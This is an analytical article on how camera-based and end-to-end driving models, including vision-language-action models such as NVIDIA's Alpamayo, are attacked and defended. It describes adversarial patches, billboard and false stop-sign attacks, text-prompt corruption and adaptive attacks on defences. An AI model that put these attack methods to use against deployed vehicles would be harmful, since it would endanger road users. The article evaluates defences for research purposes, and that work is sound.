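Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has long argued that people drive by sight and that roads are built for it. In August 2025 he added that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because when their readings conflict with the cameras' it is unclear which to trust. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses cameras, lidar and radar together and argues that each covers conditions in which another is weak. Mobileye's design for driverless cars has two perception systems, one that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Mobileye intends each to be good enough for the car to drive with that system alone, and argues that because the two are independent, it takes far less testing to show that they rarely fail together.

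Musk has a point about disagreement between sensors. In the table, the "either" rule prevents most missed objects but doubles the number of false ones, and braking for nothing is dangerous too. The table's figures also apply only if the second sensor is as good as the first. A radar that reported a false obstacle in 1 of 50 encounters would cause nearly all of the car's unnecessary braking under this rule, and its owner might well be safer without it. But this is an argument against poor sensors or poor fusion. A car without a second sensor can still make mistakes, and it has no disagreement between sensors to help detect them.

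Mobileye's argument depends on its two systems failing independently, which is difficult to prove. If they shared even 5% of their failures, then at the miss rates used above they would fail together about 50 times as often as multiplying those rates suggests. Testing each system separately would not reveal this. The company would have to test them together, for long enough to observe failures that are meant to be very rare.

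For attacks involving solid objects, the evidence favours using different types of sensor. A flashing lamp or an infrared projector leaves the lidar working, whereas extra cameras of the same type would probably share the weakness. To defeat both the camera and the lidar, an attacker has to shape a special object, aim a laser or touch the car, all of which take more effort than putting up a poster.

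For signs, the alternative to the camera is usually a map, which both kinds of design can use. Zimmer and colleagues point out that maps are often missing or out of date on new roads and at roadworks. They also expect a car to brake if it reads a 20 km/h sign where its map lists 80. Braking would be the cautious choice, but an attacker could exploit it to cause a sudden stop.

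## Are driving models that plan directly from camera images safer?

Nobody has shown that they are. A model that plans directly from camera images has no object list for an attacker to corrupt, and it can use context that a separate sign reader would ignore. However, researchers have made such models choose paths that end in simulated collisions, and engineers have fewer places inside these models to catch a mistake. None of the studies discussed here ran the same attack on both a modular system and a direct planner, so they don't show which is harder to fool.

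### How these models arrive at a path

A one-step planner chooses its path from a fixed set of candidates. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) describes four research planners that work this way. In three of them, the set contains between 4,096 and 16,384 paths. A network converts images from the front and side cameras into a grid of numerical features that represents the scene from above. Another network uses these features to score every candidate, and the planner outputs the path with the highest score. Two of the planners include predicted collisions and road departures in the score, but they derive these predictions from the same features. No separate calculation checks the chosen path against the positions of other vehicles.

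A VLA generates a path and can also explain it in words. NVIDIA has openly released one called Alpamayo. The first version, known as Alpamayo R1 or Alpamayo 1, has 10 billion parameters. It takes images from several cameras, a record of the car's recent motion and a short text prompt. It outputs a brief written reason, such as slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking, and a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. Alpamayo 1.5 adds reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs during training, and support for navigation commands.

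*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) reports that Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre processor. That is too slow to drive a car, so a carmaker would need a smaller or faster version. The paper notes that nobody yet knows whether such versions would be equally robust.

### Fog, noise and darkness

Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA tested Alpamayo R1 against natural corruption by altering the camera images from 1,996 recorded driving scenes in eight ways: four strengths of random noise, two changes of brightness and two densities of artificial fog. They measured the average distance between the planned points and the route the recorded car took. This error was 2.00 metres with clean images, compared with 6.32 metres for a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed.

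| Change to the images | Rise in average error | Stated reason changed | Path changed by more than "5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest noise | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog, visibility about 500 m | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Dense fog, visibility about 100 m | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Brightness cut to 40% | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Strongest noise | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The last column looks alarming, but the 5 metres are not a distance on the road. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured the change between the clean and corrupted paths as

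$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64} \lVert p_t^{\text{clean}} - p_t^{\text{corrupted}} \rVert^2}$$

where *p*ₜ is the position of point *t*. This adds up the differences at all 64 points instead of averaging them. If every point moves by the same distance, *D* is eight times that distance, so the threshold corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point. If the two paths drift apart steadily, they end about 1.1 metres apart.

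The paper doesn't state this reading, but its results rule out a per-point average. The clean paths were on average 2.0 metres from the recorded route and the corrupted ones 2.1 metres, so the two sets were at most about 4.1 metres apart on average, while the mean of *D* was about 10 metres. Exceeding the threshold is therefore not enough to carry a car across several lanes, contrary to what the paper suggests. *D* also doesn't distinguish a path that is slightly faster or slower from one that veers sideways.

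The small rise in average error, by contrast, may make the model look more robust than it is. The test was open-loop, meaning that the model planned from recorded images and its plan did not affect what it saw next, so small errors could not build up. A model can also do well in such a test by relying on the car's recent motion and largely ignoring the cameras. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) degraded the images given to a different VLA and found that its apparent dependence on them differed between open-loop and closed-loop tests.

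The increase in error also varied between scenes. It was largest where the car had to obey a stop signal (up to 0.36 metres) or follow another vehicle (0.34 metres). Following a vehicle also had the lowest error on clean images. Perhaps the vehicle ahead is such a strong visual cue that the model plans badly without it.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj left deliberate attacks to future work. They argue that fog and glare are part of routine driving, while attacks that use a model's gradients are still largely confined to research. That is a fair reason to start with fog, but they did not test the model's resistance to attacks.

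### Can the stated reason warn of a bad path?

Their most interesting result is that the mean value of *D* was 5.3 times as large when corruption changed the written reason. It was 21.8 metres in those cases, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same word for word. Spread evenly over the path, that is about 2.7 metres per point compared with 0.5. In one scene with the strongest noise, the reason changed from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to continuing because nothing needed attention.

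This suggests a warning system that raises an alarm whenever the reason changes. Across all eight corruptions, such an alarm would have caught 65% of the path changes above the threshold, with false alarms in 10% of the other cases. It worked best with the weakest noise, where it caught 79% with 4% false alarms, and worst with the strongest, where it caught 63% with 27% false alarms.

A car could not use this alarm as it stands, because it has no clean copy of a foggy image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing the reasons for successive frames, or training a small classifier to recognise suspicious ones, but have tested neither. False alarms would also be a bigger problem on the road. In the experiment, 44% of the paths exceeded the threshold for a bad plan, and 83% of alarms were correct. If only 100 of every 10,000 plans were bad, the same detection and false-alarm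 rates would produce about 65 correct alarms and 1,010 false ones, so only 6% of alarms would be correct.

The wording of a single reason doesn't help either, because the model wrote that the lane ahead was clear just as confidently when the images were corrupted. Writing a reason did seem to improve the path, since the average error was 11.8% lower than when the researchers suppressed the text by limiting the output to one token (a word or part of a word). They acknowledge that this is a crude way to isolate the effect of reasoning.

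Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, found a much weaker link between the model's reasoning and the path it plans. They left the camera images untouched and corrupted the text that Alpamayo receives. They kept the text's meaning but changed capital letters, scrambled words or introduced wrong characters, as a faulty speech interface might.

A closed-loop simulation test ran 50 driving clips and applied a new random corruption each time the model planned. The attack succeeded in 72% of clips with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5, meaning that the car strayed further from the recorded route than in an uncorrupted run, by more than a set amount and for a sustained period. Simulated runs vary even without corruption, and subtracting the uncorrupted run's deviation may not remove all of that variation. Success did not require a crash, and for Alpamayo 1 the successful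 attacks added about three or four collisions.

An open-loop test allowed up to 100 corruptions to be tried per scene. These changed parts of Alpamayo 1's stated reason in 76% to 89% of scenes, but made its path significantly worse in only 34%. Large changes in the reason often came with little change in the path, and the reverse also happened. Clearly written malicious instructions had almost no effect and did less damage than garbled harmless text.

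The two studies are compatible. Fog degrades the images that both the reason and the path depend on, so both tend to go wrong together, whereas corrupted text can affect one without the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe their result as a correlation and say the reason and the path may share a source without one controlling the other. A changed reason may therefore be a useful sign of bad weather or a failing camera, but it is a poor basis for detecting attacks. An attacker who knew about the alarm could look for a pattern that changes the path but not the reason, though neither study tested this.

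*ReasonBreak* has little bearing on roadside attacks, because a sticker can't alter a text prompt. An attacker would need access to the car's software or to a channel that feeds text into it. Navigation commands are one such channel in Alpamayo 1.5, and corrupting them worsened the path in 12% of scenes in the open-loop test. Cleaning up the text before it reaches the model reduced the attacks' success considerably, but it doesn't protect against altered images.

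### Changing which path wins

To attack a one-step planner, it is enough to make a dangerous path score slightly higher than a safe one. Let *m* be the safe path's lead over the dangerous one. If a change of size ‖Δ*Z*‖ in the features can move any score by at most *L*‖Δ*Z*‖, the attacker can at best lower one score and raise the other by that amount. To switch the choice, they therefore need

$$\lVert \Delta Z \rVert > \frac{m}{2L}$$

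This condition is necessary for an attack to succeed but does not guarantee success, because *L* is an upper limit on how far a score can move. A large lead therefore guarantees some protection, but an attack might or might not be possible when the lead is small. Bouzidi and colleagues incorrectly present the condition as sufficient.

Their experiments show that such attacks exist, at least for an attacker with full knowledge of the planner. They changed each pixel of the front camera's image by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, searching for changes that would push the planned path forwards or sideways, or make the car brake suddenly. Collision rates across the four planners rose from 1–11% to 26–51%. The benchmark simulated the car following each chosen path to the end, so the planner could not use the next frame to correct it.

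Attacks that targeted the path raised the collision rate of one planner, DiffusionDrive, to 38%, while attacks that aimed to disrupt the image features as much as possible left it at 1%. Measuring how badly an attack disrupts perception would not have revealed this danger.

Bouzidi and colleagues also pasted a patch digitally onto the nearest vehicle, 5 to 10 metres ahead, covering half its height and width. They first tested patches optimised for a single recorded drive, which raised collision rates from 8–17% to 25–33%. All these rates are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that the drive contained only 12 scenes and that each patch caused one to three extra collisions.

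The results over half of the benchmark's test drives are more informative, and they vary widely between planners.

| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

It isn't clear whether one patch had to work on all of these drives. The main text describes a single patch for all scenes, but the appendix describes a new patch for each drive, with the results averaged. If the appendix is right, the table doesn't show that one patch would work across many streets.

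The paper's main success rates are even less useful, because any fall in a scene's driving score counts as a success. By that standard, random patches succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases. Bouzidi and colleagues did not print a patch or test one on a car.

### Billboards and false stop signs

Other researchers have attacked driving systems built on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, compared three such designs, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. One patch, on a bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing, was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian. Another, on a motorway billboard, was meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier. The researchers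 had no access to the models' internals and needed about 6,000 queries to design each patch.

Under attack, the three designs recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without an attack. The errors typically lasted six to eight consecutive frames, with half a second between frames, so a filter that waits for a few matching frames would not have removed them.

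At the crossing, Dolphins' descriptions included the pedestrian in 21% of frames, down from 92%. LeapVAD's descriptions still included the pedestrian in 48% of frames, but it recommended accelerating in 68%. Those figures add up to 116%, so LeapVAD did both in at least 16% of frames, assuming the researchers' keyword search correctly identified mentions of the pedestrian. This is further evidence that a correct description doesn't ensure a safe action.

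In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, the same team (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a patch designed on one model works on others. They report that patches kept 73% to 91% of their original success rate when moved to a new model, where they succeeded in 58% to 74% of cases. They attribute most of the vulnerability to the vision encoder, the part of the model that converts images into features.

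Both studies measured what the model recommended in each frame, not how a car moved. They also report different success rates for what looks like the same crossing test. In one, patches designed for OmniDrive succeeded in 84.4% of cases, while the other gives a rate of 71.8% for that model. The transfer study ran only five trials per combination. Its comparison drives had no patch, so it can't show how much an ordinary colourful advertisement would have affected the models' recommendations.

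In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to make general-purpose models report a stop sign that wasn't there. They digitally altered about 1% of the area of each of 992 street photographs, then asked the models which object was most likely to influence the car's next decision. Across 12 models from 2024 and 2025, the attack succeeded in 11% to 40% of cases. The researchers designed the attack using public vision encoders, without access to the models they attacked.

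None of the 12 was a driving model. The pattern was faint, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 levels, so it might be lost in printing. Guo and colleagues tried physical patches in ten real scenes but didn't report a success rate. GPT-4o, the most vulnerable model, also helped choose where to put the patches and judged whether the attacks had worked. An independent judge would have made the comparison more convincing.

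### Fewer hand-offs, but fewer checks

A modular system loses information when one module passes its output to the next. In McAfee's tape test, for example, the cruise control received only the speed limit that the camera had read from the sign. A model that plans from the whole scene could in principle weigh the sign against the houses, the traffic and the width of the street.

There is only slight evidence that this context protects against attacks. Alpamayo largely ignored clear malicious instructions. In the *PhysPatch* test, Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, reported the false stop sign only slightly less often with extended reasoning (12.3% of cases) than without it (14.5%). The billboard attacks suggest that context can also be a weakness. When a conventional detector finds a pedestrian, it passes the pedestrian's position to the planner regardless of any nearby advertisement, whereas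 in a direct planner the advertisement can influence the choice of path.

The loss of intermediate checks is easier to demonstrate. Engineers can test each stage of a modular car separately, but a one-step planner gives them only features and scores, which are hard to interpret. A VLA's path doesn't have to follow from its written reason, so the reason isn't a reliable replacement for the modular car's object list.

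Engineers can restore some of these checks outside the model. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend a conventional geometric check on the chosen path before the path reaches the controls, and NVIDIA places independent safety checks around its own model, as described in a later section. Such a check would reject a path that runs into a parked van if the check's own sensors detect the van. A pattern that fools the model might also fool a check that uses the same cameras, which is a reason to use lidar or radar instead. Like emergency braking, the check would help less when the model misses a stop sign.

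### What public weights change

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run white-box attacks, which are difficult when the network is confidential. An attacker can try thousands of patterns at home without buying a car or being noticed. The company can't take the weights back, although a carmaker can change the version in its own cars.

Defenders benefit from the same access. Teymoorianfard and colleagues chose Alpamayo because they knew of no other public driving model from industry that offered written reasons, predicted paths and tools for both open-loop and closed-loop tests. They could measure a weakness and test a remedy without the manufacturer's permission. Outsiders studying a closed system would have to test borrowed cars, as Wang and colleagues did.

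Public weights help an attacker more when the model in the car closely resembles the public one. Evidence on whether attacks transfer between models is mixed. Bouzidi and colleagues found that attacks designed for DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on the GTRS planners, and vice versa, while attacks transferred only partly within the GTRS family. Fernandez and colleagues found strong transfer between VLM-based designs, especially between the two they class as using similar vision encoders. A car whose software started from Alpamayo's public weights would probably be more exposed than one with an unrelated network, but none of these studies tested a modified version of Alpamayo, or any version of it against a printed pattern.

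Keeping the driving model secret may also protect it less than it seems to, because many of these systems build on public vision encoders. *PhysPatch* fooled some commercial models using only such encoders. If a carmaker withholds its weights but uses a well-known encoder, attackers can still develop attacks against that encoder, while outside researchers can no longer test the complete system.

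## Which defences have held up under test?

Very few defences have held up, and none of the studies discussed here tested one on a moving car against an attacker who knew about it. Certified defences come closest, because a mathematical proof covers every attack of a stated kind. So far the proofs mostly cover a single small patch, and they fail for many traffic signs and for most objects that an attacker can stick a patch on. Researchers have tested most other defences only against attackers who didn't know about them.

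An attack is adaptive if its designer knows the defence and optimises the pattern to defeat both the defence and the network. The first two defences against patches on image classifiers were rules of thumb, and both are vulnerable to adaptive attacks, according to *DetectorGuard* (2021). One, local gradient smoothing, finds areas with unusually sharp changes between pixels, which patches tend to have, and smooths them out. An attacker can penalise sharp changes while optimising the patch so that the filter does not smooth it.

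Not every attacker will know how a defence works, and a defence that stops only published attack patterns would still stop a vandal who printed one. But a carmaker can't count on keeping either the defence or the vision network secret.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers attack the network while they train it and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. In the notation of the first section, they try to solve

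$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, as before. For the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters *θ* so that even the worst allowed change does little damage on average. The software alternates between the two, attacking the current network and then updating it on the results.

This adds no delay in the car, but it makes training much slower. If each attack takes ten steps, an update takes roughly eleven times as long as usual. The network also tends to lose some accuracy on ordinary images, and it learns to resist only the kinds of change in *S*. Crawford and colleagues' comparison showed a substantial benefit on small digital images.

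Training on blurred or darkened images can help with natural corruption, which is a different problem from attacks. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the planner of a driving VLA on such images alongside clean ones. On a planning score out of 100, the average loss under those two corruptions fell from 2.20 points to 0.38, with no loss on clean images. For corruptions left out of training, almost all the improvement came from motion blur, which closely resembles the blur used in training. Fu and colleagues did not test attacks, and an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues gives little reason to expect a benefit there, because training on random noise barely helped.

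### Defences on OpenPilot and a stop-sign detector

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same defences on two tasks. In one, OpenPilot's network estimated the distance to the vehicle ahead in recorded video, while the researchers altered the vehicle's pixels. In the other, a YOLOv8 detector had to find stop signs in photographs.

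Besides adversarial training, the defences tested included several ways of cleaning the image before the network receives it. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Randomisation resizes the image, pads it or adds noise at random, which disturbs a carefully aligned attack pattern. A third quick filter, which stores colours less precisely, made little difference to the stop-sign scores or to close-range errors. A slower method uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images, to redraw the picture without the attack.

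The distance columns show the average error under Auto-PGD, the strongest attack on that task. A positive error means the vehicle appears farther away than it is. The stop-sign columns show mean average precision under Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method and under RP2, the sticker method.

| Defence | Error, vehicle within 20 m | Error, vehicle at 60–80 m | Stop signs, fast gradient | Stop signs, RP2 |
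|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.5 m | +8.5 m | 72.7 | 89.0 |
| Median blurring | +25.6 m | +2.2 m | 85.5 | 89.5 |
| Randomisation | +5.0 m | −21.3 m | 75.6 | 87.4 |
| Training on a mix of attacks | +5.8 m | +1.5 m | 88.6 | 82.0 |
| Diffusion model | +5.0 m | −3.8 m | 97.8 | 93.7 |

Median blurring helped the stop-sign detector against the fast gradient attack but left most of the distance error at close range, where it matters most. Randomisation removed most of that error, but it made distant vehicles appear about 21 metres too close, which could cause needless braking, and it slightly lowered the stop-sign score under RP2. Testing either filter on only one of the two tasks would have led to the wrong conclusion.

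How well adversarial training worked depended on which attacks it included. After training on RP2 images alone, the detector scored 40.8 under the fast gradient attack, far below the 72.7 it scored without any defence. Training on a mix of attacks avoided this drop. Chen and colleagues warn that the mix makes distance estimates worse at long range, but the average error of −43 metres they measured there came from random noise at 60 to 80 metres. Under the three deliberate attacks, the error at that range was below 1.5 metres, so there is little evidence that mixed training worsens long-range estimates in general.

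The diffusion model did best overall but took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres. The quick filters took about 20 milliseconds, during which the car travels 0.3 metres.

All these figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because the team reused attack images that it had made against the undefended networks. In the stop-sign tests, Auto-PGD, which is normally a strong attack, also disrupted the detector less than random noise did, so withstanding it there is weak evidence that a defence works.

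### Finding the patch and covering it

A patch occupies one area of the image, so a defence can try to find it and paint over it before the detector runs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences, using 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. In their main tests, which used patches that hide people, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.7 out of 100 without a defence and 76.5 with the best one, NutNet. NutNet reconstructs the image block by block and covers the blocks it reconstructs badly, on the assumption that they don't belong in an ordinary picture. It was also among the fastest defences. Another defence, PAD, reached 76.1 but took about 30 seconds per image.

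Defences had more trouble finding patches designed to look natural. SAC, a small network trained to outline patches, gave no improvement against one such design, though these patches also did less damage even without a defence. In photographs of printed patches, PAD did worse than many other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and cover them. In a car, that error could hide a pedestrian even when there is no attack.

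Zheng and colleagues then attacked the defences adaptively, and the ranking changed. The new attacks easily defeated SAC, but PAD remained largely effective. The researchers attribute PAD's resilience to its large segmentation model, which makes it hard to calculate the gradients that an attack needs. This protection is weak, because an attacker may be able to approximate the gradients or do without them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this objection in 2018, warning that such protection gives "a false sense of security".

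The resistance of two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, has a better explanation. They detect properties that seem necessary for a patch to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the network, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. But against ordinary patches they scored only 56.7 and 58.9, well below NutNet.

*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends NutNet to driving models that answer questions in text. The system classifies each image as clean, patched or altered all over. It covers patches in grey, and can add corrective words to the model's prompt when the whole image is altered. On questions about traffic signs, the average score of the driving model Dolphins rose from 52.5% to 56.3%, as judged by another language model. This gain is hard to interpret because, with the defence, Dolphins scored higher under the mildest attack (58.8%) than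 on clean images (56.1%). The system processed 0.44 frames a second, and switching off the prompt correction raised this only to 0.46. The main attack, which Peng and colleagues call adaptive, adapts to the driving model but not to the defence.

A defence can also look for signs of a patch inside the model. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detect and Suppress* for VLAs that control simulated robot arms, so their results are not evidence about driving. They found an internal feature that became active when a patch was in view, trained a simple patch detector, and suppressed the feature whenever the detector raised an alarm. With the patch appearing ten times per run, one model's success rate rose from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% without an attack. The gains in the other three settings were 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points, small enough to be chance with 500 runs each. The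 defence also lowered the second model's success rate on clean runs from 41.4% to 36.6%. Suppressing the feature all the time did much more harm. Horiba and colleagues left attacks that the detector had not been trained on to future work.

### Checking whether the answers agree

A perception stack often contains several networks that analyse the same scene, and an attack on one may leave the others intact. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector's boxes with the output of a segmentation network, which outlines each object. Two detections agree if they overlap enough and have the same label. If the detector reports *D* objects, the segmentation network reports *G*, and *A* of them agree, their consistency score simplifies to

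$$C = \frac{2A}{D+G}$$

A low score triggers an alarm. On 1,000 road images, the best area under the curve was 99.9%, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% means perfect separation of clean and attacked images.

The attack made this fairly easy because it altered the whole image and often filled it with false boxes. If both networks would normally find the same ten objects and an attacker hid only the stop sign from the detector, *A* and *D* would be 9, *G* would be 10, and the score would still be 0.95. The three researchers note that even a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms, so one high enough to catch the hidden stop sign would cause many more. They report that the check caught a physical patch aimed at traffic signs, which is easier when the scene contains few other objects. They optimised each attack against one network at a time, but an adaptive attacker would target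 both.

Other checks compare successive frames. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) examines vehicles that share their lidar perception and measures how much the set of detected objects overlaps from one frame to the next. The overlap was about 0.8 in normal conditions and often below 0.3 under attack. *AD²* (2026) proposes a classifier that looks for inconsistencies over time and between cameras with overlapping views.

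However, an attacker can make the errors consistent. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella pattern that fools drones programmed to follow a target. The pattern is optimised to produce errors that match across models and frames, and it bypassed a range of consistency checks. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes a related problem for cars that share perception. An attack can agree with everything the car can verify for itself and falsify only the areas it can't see. Checks on single frames then find nothing wrong, so the paper proposes accumulating evidence over several frames.

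Checks over time are better suited to catching a flickering projection than a printed sign. A false stop sign on a poster stays in one place, grows steadily as the car approaches and appears in every camera that faces it, just as a real sign does. A second network helps only if the same pattern doesn't fool it too, and Fernandez and colleagues' transfer results make that doubtful for driving models with similar image encoders. A different kind of sensor is a more independent check on solid objects, though not on the wording of a sign.

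### A certified defence, step by step

A certified defence does not need to locate the patch. The method below comes from *PatchCleanser* (2021). Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*.

This example assumes that an attacker can add one square patch of at most 5 by 5 pixels, or 2.4% of the image, to a 32-by-32-pixel image of a sign. The defence uses black 9-by-9-pixel squares as masks, arranged in a 6-by-6 grid with masks starting every 5 pixels. Masks at the far edges extend slightly beyond the image. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. For example, counting from zero, a patch in columns 13 to 17 fits under the masks that cover columns 10 to 18, and the same holds for rows.

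The classifier then labels the image 36 times, once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, the defence outputs that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. It outputs the minority label only if that label stays the same under every second mask. If no minority label passes, it outputs the majority label.

To certify an image, the researchers test its clean version under every pair of masks, which makes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label for all 666, and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask M covers the patch completely, so the classifier receives the same input as it would from the clean image under M and labels it correctly. That label stays correct whichever second mask the defence adds. Under another mask, the patch may still be visible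 and cause a wrong label. But when the defence adds M as the second mask, the classifier gives the correct label, and the defence rejects the wrong one because the two disagree. The final output is therefore correct, whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows.

Traffic signs were hard to certify. With a normally trained network, only 4.8% of 2,000 test images passed all 666 checks, because a mask over the centre of a speed limit sign hides the digits. Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on images covered by pairs of masks, and the certified share rose to 60.0%. The defended network classified 93.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.2% for a normal network without the defence.

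They also attacked the images with real patches, and the defended network classified 85.7% of the images correctly. However, they had designed those patches against the network without its masks. With the masks, the network's accuracy against the worst possible patch is between 60.0% and 85.7%.

The certificate holds only for one patch that fits under a mask. On a sign 75 centimetres wide that fills the image, the patch could be about 12 centimetres across. The certificate doesn't cover the several stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on their stop sign, or Ji and colleagues' ring around the edge. Researchers can also certify only test images whose correct labels they already know. A car can't certify a sign as it drives past, so the 60% estimates how often the protection would hold for similar signs.

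The classifier must run between 36 and 666 times per frame for each sign. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for certification, which now grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work.

### From a cropped sign to a whole street

These results depend on the sign having already been found and cropped. A detector has to search the whole scene, which has no single label to compare across the masked images, and a mask that covers the patch may also cover a pedestrian.

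*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) combines detections from different parts of the image instead of requiring them to agree. It divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and runs the detector on the two parts that each line creates, 120 runs in all. If a line doesn't cross the adversarial patch, one of its two parts is free of the patch. If the detector finds an object in that part, the attacker can't suppress the detection, and the defence keeps it or a box that overlaps it.

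The defence could guarantee detection of 58.9% of the objects in one collection of everyday photographs when a patch covered 1% of the image and was far from the object. When the patch could lie on the object, as a sticker on a sign does, the figure fell to 18.0%, and to 15.5% in a harder collection. These figures are generous because they count an object as detected if the defence was certain to find any part of it. With two patches of half the size, the guarantee covered only 5.1% of objects in a small test. Precision on clean images fell by only about one point, but the defence needed eight graphics processors to reach 25 frames a second.

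Distance makes the problem worse. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a square patch covering the assumed 1% is 144 pixels wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 75-centimetre stop sign 20 metres away is only about 38 pixels wide, so the patch could cover it entirely, and no defence could then recover it. A useful guarantee for distant signs would have to assume a much smaller patch.

The guarantee also covers only attacks that hide objects. An attacker who wants to create a false object has more chances to succeed, because any of the 120 runs can add one. The rule that accepts an object if either of two sensors reports it has a similar weakness.

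Certified methods can also do worse against known attacks. Zheng and colleagues measured an average precision of 69.2 with *ObjectSeeker* and 87.4 with NutNet under one such attack on YOLO v3. An engineer choosing between them has to weigh NutNet's better results on known patches against *ObjectSeeker*'s guarantee, which extends to untried patches but only for some objects.

### Which results faced an informed attacker?

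*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, classifies 115 of the 237 works it reviews as mainly about defence, but few of the results above come from adaptive tests. A "no" in the table means that the defence has not been tested against an informed attacker, though SAC's failure is a reason not to assume that it would withstand one.

| Defence | Did the attacker know the defence? | Result |
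|---|---|---|
| Image cleaning and adversarial training on OpenPilot and YOLOv8 | No | Gains on one task, sometimes losses on the other |
| SAC | Yes | Failed easily |
| PAD | Yes | Largely held, but takes 30 seconds per image |
| Zmask and Jedi | Yes | Largely held, but weaker against ordinary patches |
| Detector compared with segmentation network | No | Near-perfect detection of whole-image attacks |
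| *NutVLM* | No | Small gain in answers about signs |
| *Detect and Suppress* (robot arms) | No | One clear gain in four settings |
| *GWMDriveVLA* | No attack tested | Better under blur and darkness |
| Double masking of cropped signs | Yes, by proof | 60.0% of images certified against one small patch |
| *ObjectSeeker* | Yes, by proof | 15.5% to 18.0% of objects certified with a patch on the object |

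## What does a hardware platform such as NVIDIA DRIVE guarantee?

The safety certificates of a driving platform support the claim that its computer runs the driving software correctly, or detects when it can't. They don't show that the software will recognise a doctored stop sign, which NVIDIA treats as a separate problem in its documents. The platform still affects how vulnerable a car is to such attacks, because it limits how much checking the car can do between frames and may lead many cars to share the same software.

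### What NVIDIA supplies

NVIDIA's current in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, combines ordinary processors with a graphics processor for neural networks on one chip. NVIDIA gives its top speed as 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, about four times that of its predecessor, Orin.

The platform's operating system is called DriveOS. In June 2026, NVIDIA described the next generation of DriveOS, Halos Core, as the lowest of three software layers. Halos Core includes a hypervisor, which isolates programs so that a failure in one can't spread to the vehicle's controls. The middle layer connects the driving software to the sensors and the vehicle, schedules the software's tasks and records data. The top layer contains rule-based safety functions such as automatic emergency braking.

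Hyperion is a reference design, with a computer and a full set of sensors, that carmakers can build on. According to NVIDIA's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, the current version, Hyperion 10, has two Thor chips, 14 cameras, nine radars, three lidars and 12 ultrasonic sensors. NVIDIA designed it to keep driving if one sensor or chip fails.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has called its whole vehicle safety programme Halos. It covers the hardware and software above, tools for training and simulation, and a laboratory that checks whether other companies have combined their products safely with NVIDIA's. The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the laboratory to inspect against standards for functional safety, SOTIF, cybersecurity and AI. However, the laboratory belongs to NVIDIA, and its certificates don't approve a car for the road. According to NVIDIA (2025), partners pass the certificates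 on to the agencies that approve cars.

### Which cars use it in late 2026

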